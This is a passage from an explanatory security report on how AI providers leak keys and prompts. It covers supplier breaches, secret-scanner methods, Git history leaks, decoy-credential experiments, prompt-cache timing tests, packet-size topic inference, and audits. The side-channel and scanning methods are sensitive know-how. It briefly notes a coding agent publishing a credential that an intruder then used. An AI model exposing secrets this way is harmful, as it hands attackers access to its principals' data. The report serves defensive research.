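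**Notion.** Notion used Fireworks to run models inside its product and to classify AI chats for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that attackers had reached a small set of its data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks the next morning and deleted all its data there on 4 November.

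On 6 November Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have reached customer data. Two days later it gave Notion the affected dataset, which contained chat transcripts. On 9 November Notion contacted the affected customers, who made up less than 1% of its workspaces. Notion does not specify which intrusion was responsible, but the dates fit the one on 24 October.

Notion could still examine the dataset four days after deleting its data from Fireworks, so at least one copy had survived, perhaps because investigators had preserved it. A customer needs such a copy to find out what a thief took. The surviving copy also shows that a customer cannot treat its own deletion as proof that the supplier has nothing left.

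Fireworks had promised Notion that it would not keep any data, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), but Notion learned during its investigation that data from the services it used had remained at Fireworks. 杨 reports that Fireworks said its inference service had zero data retention by default and that it had no evidence of prompts or answers leaking from that service. Both accounts could be accurate if the transcripts were in a dataset for the Insights jobs and the zero-retention promise did not cover that storage in practice.

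Most of the stolen transcripts had no label identifying their author or workspace. This gives some privacy to a person who discussed an illness, but an API key pasted into a transcript is still exposed because it works without a name attached. Notion advised affected customers to rotate any secrets they had typed into its AI. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported on 17 November that the exposed data included keys to other companies' services.

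### OpenAI and Mixpanel

A supplier can also leak customer details without holding any keys or prompts. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where programmers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, and on 25 November it gave OpenAI the affected dataset. OpenAI published a notice the next day.

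OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers among the data that the attacker may have taken. It says the attacker did not take chats, API requests, passwords or API keys. OpenAI therefore did not ask anyone to rotate keys, but it warned people to expect fraudulent emails. A criminal who knows a programmer's name and account number could write a convincing message that links to a fake OpenAI login page and steal the password entered there.

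OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other vendors. In December it corrected the notice to say that the data also covered some ChatGPT users, such as people who had submitted requests to its help centre. OpenAI could have reduced the loss by sending Mixpanel less data. An analytics company can count page visits using a random number for each visitor, and does not usually need names or email addresses.

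### How long detection and notice took

The organisations differ greatly in how quickly they noticed a theft and told the people affected. These delays are also counted from different starting points, because some organisations never established, or never disclosed, when the theft began.

| Incident | From theft or misuse to detection | From detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Unknown; GitGuardian found the key by 2 March | 59 days until GitGuardian contacted the security team |
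| METR, 2026 | About three weeks | Four to five months until the public account |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Probably a few days | Less than a week |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Hours | Same day |
| Fireworks, 6 October 2026 | Unknown | 3 days to Uber; 32 more until Uber notified state authorities |
| Fireworks, 24 October 2026 | Same day | 9 days to Notion; 16 days to Notion's customers |
| Cursor's malicious extension, 2026 | About 11 hours | Same day or the next |
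| Mixpanel, 2025 | Unknown | 17 days until OpenAI's public notice |

The harm from a delay in disclosure depends partly on whether the people left uninformed need to act. METR revoked its key and told the models' developer long before it informed the public, and nobody else needed to act. Only Notion's customers could cancel the keys they had pasted into their chats, but they had no reason to do so for 16 days after the intrusion.

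The type of key determines how much time a company has to respond to a theft. In the case Read and McCarthy followed, heavy use began four days after the theft, so a warning on the third day would have prevented most of the cost. At Uber, the credentials gave access to stored records, and the attacker had finished reading them before the warning came.

A supplier often delays its notice because it is still working out whose secrets the intruder took. On the day it discovers an intrusion, it can instead warn every customer whose secrets it holds and send the details later. Some customers will then replace keys that nobody stole, as most of Braintrust's customers may have done. Replacing a key takes about an hour, while a stolen key can cost its owner more than $100,000 in a day.

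## Scans of public code and internet-facing servers

Incident reports show how companies lose keys but not how often. Scans give a better idea of the frequency, because a researcher can search thousands of repositories, websites or servers in the same way and count the exposed secrets. The total depends heavily on where the researcher looks and what the scanner recognises as a secret.

### How a scanner finds a key

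Most scanners start by searching for known patterns. Some secret keys from the payment company Stripe begin with "sk_live", and a Telegram bot token is a number, a colon and a string of letters and digits. TruffleHog, a free scanner, detects more than 800 types of secret.

Small details of a scanner's search pattern can affect whether it finds a key. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) varied only the character that follows a key. Gitleaks, another free scanner, missed the key for eight of sixteen characters that are common in real code. TruffleHog found Amazon cloud keys when the key's identifier and matching secret were in the same file, but missed them when the identifier appeared alone. This is a reasonable choice because the identifier does not work without the secret.

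Passwords have no fixed pattern, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, in bits per character:

Entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is each distinct character's share of the string. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 and "password" scores 2.75, while eight different characters score 3, the maximum for that length. Entropy therefore hardly separates a short random password from a word, but it works better on long keys. A random key of 32 letters and digits usually scores about 4.5, and ordinary English of the same length scores below 4. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study that combined patterns with entropy and found secrets in more than 100,000 repositories.

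A scanner can test whether a key is live by sending the provider a harmless request, such as asking Amazon which account the key belongs to. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues tested keys this way in *Keys on Doormats* (2026), after TruffleHog found them in about 10 million websites. Of roughly 2 million candidate keys for 14 services, 1,748 worked.

| Service | Strings that matched | Live keys | Share live |
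|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | Less than 0.01% |
| OpenAI | 1,037 | 181 | 17% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |

TruffleHog's pattern for GitHub tokens also matches tracking numbers and file hashes, which are common on the web. Most of the rejected OpenAI strings were real keys that had already been revoked.

A scan without a live test can raise many false alarms or miss most of the secrets. In *IssueGuard* (2026), TruffleHog and Gitleaks each found at least 90% of the secrets in bug reports, but only about half of their alerts were right. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), 75% of the alerts from GitHub's own scanner were right, but it found only 6% of the secrets.

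Live tests cannot check every secret, because an outsider cannot test the password to an internal database. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) estimates that a company that acts only on keys confirmed as live would ignore 46% of its critical secrets, as classified by GitGuardian's own risk score.

### Why deletion fails

Programmers usually keep code in Git, the software on which GitHub is built. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that each commit, or saved version, is a snapshot of the whole project and points to the commit before it. If a programmer deletes a key and commits the change, the new snapshot won't contain the key, but the old one still will.

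A programmer can also rewrite the history, replacing the old commits with clean ones. The old snapshots then have no name pointing to them, but Git keeps them until it next clears out unused data. *Silent Success* (2026) reports this problem with a published list of words that was meant to stay private. Rewriting the history would have left the list recoverable from the hosting company for an unknown time, so the whole repository was deleted and replaced with a new one.

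Deleting a repository does not remove other people's copies. Anyone can fork a public GitHub project, which copies it to their own account. GitHub stores related forks together, so a commit from a deleted fork can remain available through the original project to anyone who has the commit's identifier.

Keys can also leak through build logs and container images. Automated jobs that test or package software write logs, and a badly written command can print a key into them. Developers often package the finished software in a container image, which stores files in layers. If a programmer adds a key in one layer and deletes it in the next, anyone who downloads the image can still read it in the earlier layer.

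All the developers interviewed for *Pushed by Accident* (2022) had experienced a leak of secrets. Ten had revoked or replaced the secret, but three had done neither, and several misunderstood how Git works. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) warns that companies may consider an incident closed once they have cleaned the repository's history.

Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of the affected websites. Within two weeks, the number of exposures on the sites had fallen by 50%, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%. About five months later, more keys had stopped working, yet the number of exposures had risen again. The researchers think some sites had accidentally republished keys.

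### The Forbes AI 50

In November 2025, Wiz published a study of the private companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of promising AI businesses that includes Anthropic. Google, Microsoft and Meta are not eligible for the list because their shares trade publicly. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) credits the study to Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

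Wiz's *Exposure Report* found verified secrets from 65% of the Forbes AI 50 companies. According to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*, that percentage covers only the companies with a GitHub presence. Wiz left out "the few" others without giving their number. The figure cannot be a share of all 50, because 32 companies would be 64% and 33 would be 66%. If Wiz left out no more than five and rounded to the nearest per cent, it found leaks at 32 of 49 companies, 31 of 48 or 30 of 46.

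The researchers searched more places than an ordinary scan does: the full history of each company's repositories, forks, deleted forks, the logs of automated jobs, and gists (text snippets shared on GitHub). They also searched the personal repositories of employees and contributors. To find these people, they looked at who followed the company's account, who had contributed code, and who had matching accounts on sites such as Hugging Face.

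Searching personal repositories made sense because Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, an earlier and less systematic study, found that 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' own repositories. The Forbes study's scanner also recognised keys for newer AI services, such as Perplexity and Groq, that other scanners often miss.

The most serious example came from a company that Wiz did not have permission to name. A deleted fork contained a Hugging Face token that gave access to about 1,000 private models. Employees of the same company had also leaked keys to Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs, and these exposed the training data for many private models. Wiz also found keys that could be used to manage LangChain's account on its own monitoring service. The voice company ElevenLabs leaked an enterprise-tier API key in a plain-text settings file.

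Almost half of Wiz's disclosures either failed to reach the company or received no reply. The share of companies that did not answer is unclear, because Wiz does not say how many it contacted and may have sent some of them several reports. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed their leaks promptly.

The 65% figure covers each company's whole history, so it would overstate how often companies leak keys today. Suppose a company has a 19% chance each year of leaking a key that nobody revokes. After five years, the chance of at least one such leak is 65%. A young company with the same habits would be much less likely to have one.

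Size matters in the same way. If every employee and contributor has a 2% chance of leaking a key, the chance that a company has at least one leak rises quickly:

Chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of people

This gives 25% for 14 people, 43% for 28 people and 87% for 100. A large company is therefore much more likely to appear among the leakers than an equally careful small one.

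Two companies in the study do not fit a simple link between size and leaks. One had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, but it leaked a secret. Another had 60 public repositories and 28 members, and Wiz found no leaks. Wiz thinks the second company probably manages its secrets well. That may be true, but in the example above, a company with 28 people would have a 57% chance of a clean result by luck alone. The scanner could also have missed something.

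The study cannot show that AI companies are worse than others, because Wiz did not search a comparison group of ordinary software companies in the same way. An earlier Wiz study found secrets at about 20% of the organisations it checked, but Wiz chose those organisations differently and did not claim they were representative. Wiz also sells a secrets scanner, so it benefits from a high figure, which is a reason to want the missing numbers. However, the companies that fixed their leaks would have had no reason to do so if the keys were not theirs.

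### Keys for AI services

GitGuardian, which sells a secret scanner, scans public commits across GitHub. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, up 34% from the year before. The number of public commits grew by 43%, so the number of new secrets per commit fell slightly.

The growth figure also depends on GitGuardian's methods. Its previous report counted 23.8 million secrets in 2024, which would make the increase only 21%. For the new report, GitGuardian ran its old data through a better filter for false alarms, which probably cut the 2024 total by more than 2 million.

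Keys for AI services made up 1,275,105 of the secrets in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Some of this increase may come from better labelling. GitGuardian added 105 detectors for particular services during the year, many of them for AI. It says these detectors identify secrets that it might previously have counted as generic.

Most of these keys probably belong to customers of AI companies rather than to the companies themselves. GitGuardian found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys, for example, because many programmers had started using DeepSeek and GitHub's automatic blocking did not yet cover the new provider. Revoking leaked keys automatically would still reduce the harm, and it could have ended the xAI leak sooner.

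*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) treats GitGuardian's earlier count as a vendor's measurement and concludes from it only that programmers who build AI agents work amid many exposed credentials. The newer figures also support that conclusion, but they do not rank AI companies by security.

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits written with Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, about twice the average for all public commits. But its monthly figures peak at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, and fall to 13 per 1,000 by December. A yearly average cannot exceed the highest monthly figure, so GitGuardian either counted the two figures differently or made a mistake. The monthly figures suggest that the gap between Claude Code users and other programmers had closed by the end of the year.

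GitGuardian also found secrets in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories probably belong to its customers, who may not be typical. It separately searched code and image stores that companies had left open by accident and found 80,000 secrets, about 10,000 of them live. Around 18% of the image stores went offline within weeks, but some of their keys still worked.

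### Apps on model-sharing sites

In *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), Gu, Pu and colleagues from universities and the Chinese security company Qi-Anxin studied public apps built around AI models and hosted on Hugging Face, Replicate or ModelScope. They collected the code, container images and descriptions of 972,546 apps between September 2024 and December 2025. A scanner found 3,418 different tokens written into 4,846 of the apps (0.5%). Most of the tokens were in Hugging Face apps, even though Hugging Face scans for secrets with TruffleHog.

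An official Replicate app leaked a Hugging Face token for the Replicate team's own account in its container image. The token spread through copying to the images of 76 other apps.

Developers who followed the platforms' advice and stored a key in protected settings could still leak it if their app printed it to a log that strangers could read. The researchers' software flagged 936 apps for this. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed only 94 leaks. In many of the other cases, the app had printed just the first few characters of a key. If the unchecked apps were similar, about 176 of the 936 were real leaks. The paper's list of main contributions still describes all 936 as credential leaks.

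The software also flagged 9,372 apps that logged what users typed. Prompts were the most common type of data logged, and 62 apps logged medical information. These apps show how easily a log can expose a user's text, but they are weak evidence about large AI developers, because organisations own only 1.7% of the Hugging Face accounts with an app.

### Keys in live websites

The website study by Demir and colleagues avoids several of these problems. The researchers started with a defined population, the home pages in a September 2025 archive of popular websites, and counted only keys that worked. They found exposed keys on 5,693 of 9.3 million domains, or about 0.06%. This is a minimum because they tested keys for only 14 services.

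They also found leaks that a search of GitHub would miss. Before publishing a website, programmers often use a tool that combines many files into one, and this tool can copy a key from a private settings file into the public result. Of the exposures in JavaScript, the language that runs in visitors' browsers, 62% were in these combined files.

The keys had been visible for an average of 12 months. The researchers looked up which repositories each of the 119 GitHub tokens could open. Together the tokens could open 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token could open 3,496 and others none, so the number of live keys is a poor measure of how much a thief could reach. GitGuardian likewise estimates that about 10% of working secrets have little impact, for example because they open only a test system.

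### Open AI servers

Scans of servers look for running programs instead of keys. The scanner tries to connect to many internet addresses on the ports a particular program normally uses, and identifies the program from its reply. Ollama, free software for running AI models on one's own computer, normally accepts connections only from that computer. It does not require a password, so if the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use it.

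*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan that the security company Rapid7 ran on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers and read each server's list of models. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list contained signs that a stranger had accessed the server. The lists on 3,091 servers included odd names such as "zzvitals-beacon", sometimes with the server's own address in the name, and those on 1,817 included models from a bare numerical address instead of a normal website.

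The true share could be higher, because a stranger who only uses a model already on the server adds nothing to the list. It could also be lower, because the owner might have downloaded some of the unusual models. Some of the odd names may come from people who were testing for open servers and did no other harm.

Other scans cover more kinds of software but give weaker evidence. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, found 36,769 exposed AI services. Only 2% required a login before returning a page. Some of the other 98% may still have been protected by a password, because many programs show everyone a page that asks for one.

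*Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys, a company that maps the internet, found 63% growth in exposed AI infrastructure over nine months. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exposure of industrial control systems grew by only 4%. If the total number of AI servers also grew by 63%, their owners were no more careless than before. Censys cannot calculate the share of AI servers at risk because a scan from outside cannot detect the ones that are properly hidden.

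Identifying a server's owner from a scan is also difficult. Many AI programs run on rented machines, and the address usually reveals the cloud company but not its customer. An open Ollama server could belong to a student or to a large developer. Firms that grade companies' security from outside have the same problem.

### What a better study would measure

A fair comparison of AI developers would start with a published list of companies, including those with no GitHub account, and a matched group of other software companies. The researchers would search the same kinds of places for each company and count only leaks from a recent period, such as the past year. They could then allow for size:

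Leak rate = live keys newly exposed in a year ÷ number of developers searched

A company with 400 developers and four leaks would have one leak per 100 developers, while one with 50 developers and two leaks would have four per 100. Wiz's method would count both only as companies that leaked.

The study would also need to estimate what its scanner missed. Some companies might agree to hide harmless test keys in their repositories, old commits and build logs. If the scanner found eight of ten test keys and 20 real keys, that would suggest about 25 real keys in total, provided they were as easy to find as the test keys.

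After reporting each leak, the researchers could test the key every day to see how long the company took to revoke it. Demir and colleagues did this for two weeks. The results would show how well a company responds to leaks, which matters because even a careful company will occasionally leak a key.

A harmless request shows that a leaked key works, but finding out which files it opens may require logging in to somebody else's system. GitHub and Hugging Face could look up a leaked token's permissions in their own records without using the token, then publish totals for AI developers and other industries without naming customers.

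## Experiments with decoy keys and shared servers

A scan can count exposed keys, but it rarely shows whether anyone took them. Researchers can find out by planting a fake key and waiting for someone to use it. They can also open two accounts with the same provider and test whether activity on one affects the other. In both experiments, they know exactly what they introduced, so they can trace the effects back to it.

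### How a decoy credential works

A decoy credential, also called a canary token, is a fake secret planted so that any attempt to use it reveals a leak. A common type is an access key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The key works, but its account is empty and logs every request. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so any request means that a person or program got it from wherever the researcher put it.

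Decoys are most useful if each one goes to only one place. If a researcher sent the same key to ten providers, a login would show only that at least one of them had leaked it. If every prompt contains a different key, the researcher can look up the provider, model and privacy setting used for the prompt that leaked. The theft must have happened after the researcher sent the prompt and before the key was first used, a period that may last a day or several months.

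A single login with a decoy key is weak evidence of theft, because it may come from a program that searches for leaked keys and tests whether they work. Such a program normally stops after logging in, while a thief goes on to look for files. A visit to a decoy link, a web address that appears nowhere else, is even weaker evidence, because many programs open links automatically, for example to check them for malware.

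### Two million prompts

Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at Dragos, which mainly protects industrial systems, sent about two million prompts containing decoy secrets to widely used AI services. The decoys included AWS keys, passwords, links and references to private code repositories (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). The team sent each decoy in only one prompt, to only one provider.

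KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how the researchers also mapped the companies each prompt passed through. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, because each company along the route wraps the next one's error message in its own. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. One provider can be on many routes, so 2,000 is not the number of providers tested.

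In the largest of the three breaches Dragos found, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in a few short periods in late October. They copied every request Dragos sent to the provider involved during those periods, including some the provider rejected before running a model. Dragos concluded that the thieves were copying requests as they arrived. If so, zero data retention could not have protected the requests. KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed this explanation.

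The thieves listed stored files, searched for more secrets and tried to create accounts of their own, making tens of thousands of requests to AWS. This behaviour rules out a harmless scanner. They used one key the day after Dragos sent it and were still using it three weeks later. Keys from two of the providers turned up on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had broken into both. The providers would have struggled to discover this from their own logs.

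Other decoys revealed leaks that involved no break-in. The marketplace sellers who tried logins from other people's prompts only had to offer the lowest price and switch on logging to see those prompts. Dragos also caught an aggregator quietly sending some of its traffic to the sellers' marketplace. The aggregator's operator told Dragos this had stopped.

The links produced the most ambiguous results. An unnamed Chinese AI developer's system opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero data retention or no data collection. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that test links sent to models from the Chinese developer MiniMax were opened 40 to 130 hours later. On 24 November MiniMax said that its security monitoring had saved links from some forwarded requests and opened some of them automatically.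 According to *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026), the company said it had found no evidence that prompts or answers had reached third parties. If that explanation is right, the opened links show that a privacy promise was broken but not that data was stolen.

Somebody posted one link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy of the link. Dragos took this as evidence that the whole prompt had been stored, but a log containing only links would also have been enough. The people who opened the link may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

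### The decoys in Together AI's samples

An intruder downloaded Together AI's test samples after a coding agent published the credential for them, then tried five of Dragos's decoy keys. This showed that the intruder was searching the prompts for working secrets. Dragos began its experiment in July, so the decoys probably came from the July samples rather than the June ones. The decoys do not establish that Together AI was one of the three unnamed providers with breaches.

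Two other providers have confirmed problems of the kind *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) looked for. The paper reports that an intruder at Phala could read requests to one model from 21 October to 8 November. These dates overlap with the largest breach, but the overlap is not enough to identify Phala as the provider. Novita said a routing error had sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own service.

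### What a silent decoy means

Dragos could not conclude that the other providers were safe. A thief may copy only some of the prompts and try only some of the secrets in them. If each decoy has the same independent chance of being copied and used, then:

Chance that no decoy raises an alarm = (1 − c × u)ⁿ

Here c is the share of prompts that the thief copies, u is the share of copied secrets that the thief tries, and n is the number of decoys. If the thief copies 1% of prompts and tries 10% of the copied secrets, there is a 37% chance that the thief tries none of 1,000 decoys and the theft goes undetected. With 5,000 decoys, the chance falls below 1%.

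The late October thefts came in bursts, so the decoys' chances of being stolen were not independent. If a thief copies prompts for only two hours in a month, even thousands of decoys sent on other days will not detect the theft. A tester who spreads decoys evenly through the month has a much better chance of catching the thief than one who sends them all in an afternoon.

Adding more decoys does not help catch a thief who never tries the keys. Such a thief might be a competitor who wants prompts for training a model, or a spy who wants business plans. Careful thieves can also avoid some decoys, because TruffleHog recognises certain widely used AWS decoys without logging in.

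A lack of activity on a decoy may also be temporary. Cornelißen reports that one large US provider opened a decoy link more than two months after receiving it in a single request. A tester who stopped monitoring after a month would have recorded that link as unopened.

After seeing the results, OpenRouter removed the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's version of one model), some as a precaution. OpenRouter is adapting the decoy tests to run continually, and it will require validation before it restores the label. Repeated tests are more useful than a single test because a provider can change its logging or routing the next day. They work best if providers cannot distinguish the test prompts from ordinary ones.

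### How quickly thieves use published keys

Researchers also publish decoys to measure how soon somebody uses them. In its *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*, the security company Orca found that this time varied enormously depending on where the decoy was published.

| Where Orca left the AWS key | Time until first use |
|---|---|
| GitHub | About 2 minutes |
| Public storage bucket | About 8 hours |
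| Amazon's public store for container images | Nearly 4 months |

GitHub provides a live feed of public changes, so a thief's program can check new code as it appears. A thief has to find a storage bucket's address before searching it, and container images are large and slow to search. The results come from a small number of decoys, so the order of the places is more reliable than the exact times.

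Other experiments also found misuse within minutes. Palo Alto Networks' research team reported in 2023 that criminals had begun using AWS keys within five minutes of their appearing on GitHub. In 2025 the security company Entro published AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average, and the fastest came after nine. Some of the intruders checked which AI models the account could use.

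At these speeds, an email asking an employee to revoke a key will usually arrive too late, which strengthens the case for automatic revocation. But these experiments all used AWS keys, which thieves have long searched for and known how to exploit. They do not show that anyone used the key xAI leaked.

Attackers may take longer to exploit a newly announced software flaw, because they first have to work out how to use it. In April 2026 an advisory described a flaw that exposed the database of LiteLLM, the gateway whose package criminals had poisoned the month before. The first recorded targeted attempt came 36 hours later. This is an observation of one real flaw, and earlier attempts may have gone unnoticed. A company that installed security updates once a week could easily have been too late.

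### Shared prompt caches

Once a provider has cached the beginning of a prompt, the next prompt that starts with the same text gets a faster response. If customers share the cache, one customer can send a guess and learn from the response time whether somebody else recently sent the same text.

Long private prompts are hard to guess, which limits the danger, but prompts built on standard documents are more exposed. If a law firm's prompts always begin with the same form, an outsider who knows the form might need to guess only a client's name. The outsider cannot get a more reliable timing just by repeating a guess, because the first attempt may put the guess in the cache.

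Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University tested real providers in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). They used their own accounts and random text, so they did not need to read anybody else's prompts:

1. One account sent a long random prompt, which the provider might then cache.
2. An account in another organisation sent a prompt with the same beginning and measured the time until the response started.
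3. The second account also timed new random prompts, which could not already be in the cache.
4. The researchers repeated this to collect 250 timings of each type and compared them.

They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two sets of measurements:

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F₁(t) − F₂(t)

F₁(t) is the share of possibly cached prompts that received a response within time t, and F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 80% of the first group but only 10% of the second received a response within 0.3 seconds, D is at least 0.7. If caching makes no difference, the chance of a gap of at least D is approximately:

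p ≈ exp(−2 × n × m ÷ (n + m) × D²)

With 250 timings in each group (n = m = 250), this becomes exp(−250 × D²). The researchers reported caching only if p was below one in 100 million, which requires a gap of about 27 percentage points. This strict threshold made false alarms very unlikely despite the many tests, but it also made the researchers more likely to miss a small effect.

The team found caching at eight of the 17 providers it tested. Seven shared a cache between customers: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for search. The timings also revealed unpublished details of that model's design.

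The researchers ran the tests in September and October 2024 and told the providers what they had found. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between customers or explaining their caching more clearly, so the list of seven does not show which providers share caches now. A negative result also does not prove that a provider does not share caches between customers, because the two accounts' requests may have gone to different servers, each with its own cache.

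A provider can prevent this leak by giving each customer a separate cache, but it has to repeat computation when different customers send the same text. It could instead delay cached responses to match the speed of new ones, which saves computation, but customers lose the faster responses.

### Whisper Leak

Encryption hides the words of a conversation but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it over the internet. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it, so the packets form a pattern. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record this pattern without breaking the encryption or entering the AI company's systems.

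In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether the sizes and timing of packets reveal a conversation's topic. They asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the money-laundering conversations from that packet data alone.

For many models, the software scored above 98% on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how often its alarms are right. In a more realistic case, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, the researchers reported that the software could find 5 to 20% of the target conversations for many models without any false alarms.

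The claim of no false alarms is less certain than it sounds. Even if the software made no mistakes on 11,700 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce between two and three false alarms on average, while the software would find the one real target at most a fifth of the time. The experiment clearly shows that packets reveal information about a conversation's topic, but it is weaker evidence that somebody could pick out a few individuals among millions of users.

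OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced protections after the researchers contacted them. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of an answer to disguise its size. Microsoft's researchers judged that their own company's change had reduced the risk enough that the attack was no longer practical. Some other providers declined to make changes or did not reply.

McDonald and Bar Or also tested sending several words at once and adding fake packets. Every method made the software less accurate, but none stopped the leak completely. Zero data retention does not help, because the observer uses packets collected on the network, not the provider's stored data. A provider can also change the traffic pattern unintentionally, for instance by sending more words in each packet to speed up its answers. Researchers then have to collect new traffic and retrain their software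 to find out whether the leak remains.

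## Audits and certificates

With a company's cooperation, an auditor can compare its stated controls with its internal records. The auditor can then find out whether the company cancels former employees' logins and which staff can read stored prompts. Scans and decoys cannot show this because they test the company from outside.

Suppose an AI company states that it cancels employees' access within a day of their leaving. An auditor asks who does this and how, then gets a list of everyone who left during the year. For some of those people, the auditor compares the last day of work with the date the login stopped working. A careful auditor also checks the list against the payroll, because anyone missing from the list can't be selected for this comparison. The auditor then records any failures, called exceptions, and signs an opinion on whether the company's stated controls, as a whole, exist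 and work. This signed opinion is called an attestation. It can be favourable even if the auditor found a few exceptions, so customers need to read the details as well as the opinion.

### SOC 2, ISO certificates and penetration tests

American business customers often ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which accountants issue under rules set by their professional body, the AICPA. According to TechInformed, a report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, so a company can have a valid SOC 2 report even if no auditor has examined how it handles personal data.

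In a Type 1 report, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A company that began reviewing its staff's access in May could get a Type 1 report in June and abandon the reviews in July. A Type 2 audit covering the rest of the year should reveal that the reviews had stopped.

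ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company lists its risks, chooses controls for them and regularly checks the results. An outside certification body audits this process and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. ISO 42001, published in 2023, takes a similar approach to managing AI. It covers matters such as who is responsible for an AI system and how the system affects people, so an ISO 42001 certificate is weak evidence that a company protects its API keys.

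In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. Testers can combine small weaknesses that would each look harmless on a checklist, much as the intruder at Cursor used one stolen credential to find the next. If the testers find nothing, the defences may be good, or the testers may have had too little time or skill.

The company being examined normally pays for all of these and has a large say in what they cover.

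| Examination | What the outsider examines | Who sets the scope | Who can usually read the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls on one date | The company, which describes the system and its controls | Customers who agree to keep it confidential |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design of controls, plus a sample of records from the whole period | The company, as for Type 1 | Customers who agree to keep it confidential |
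| ISO 27001 | The process for managing security, plus sample records and interviews | The company, subject to the certifier's review | Anyone can see the certificate, but the audit report is usually private |
| ISO 42001 | The process for managing AI, plus sample records and interviews | The company, subject to the certifier's review | Anyone can see the certificate, but the audit report is usually private |
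| Penetration test | Whatever the testers have permission to attack | The company, in agreement with the testers | The company; customers sometimes get a summary |

Companies advertise their audits on "trust pages". In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Together AI and Fireworks AI advertised SOC 2 Type 2 reports, and Anthropic announced an ISO 42001 certificate that January. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covered its API and the business versions of ChatGPT, so it gave users of the free version little assurance.

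Together AI and Fireworks AI both lost customers' data in 2026, which shows that a SOC 2 badge does not guarantee that a customer's data is safe. Their auditors did not necessarily make mistakes, because a SOC 2 report covers a past period, and Together AI's repository of prompt samples may have been outside the scope. Two cases are also too few to show whether audited companies have fewer breaches than others.

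The date of an audit matters too. In December 2025 Delve, which sells software that helps companies pass these audits, had a trust page with the words "Live monitoring" at the top, but the most recent SOC 2 audit listed there was from January.

### What a clean sample shows

An auditor rarely has time to check every record. If a share f of the company's access changes are faulty and the auditor picks n of them at random:

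Chance of seeing no fault = (1 − f)ⁿ

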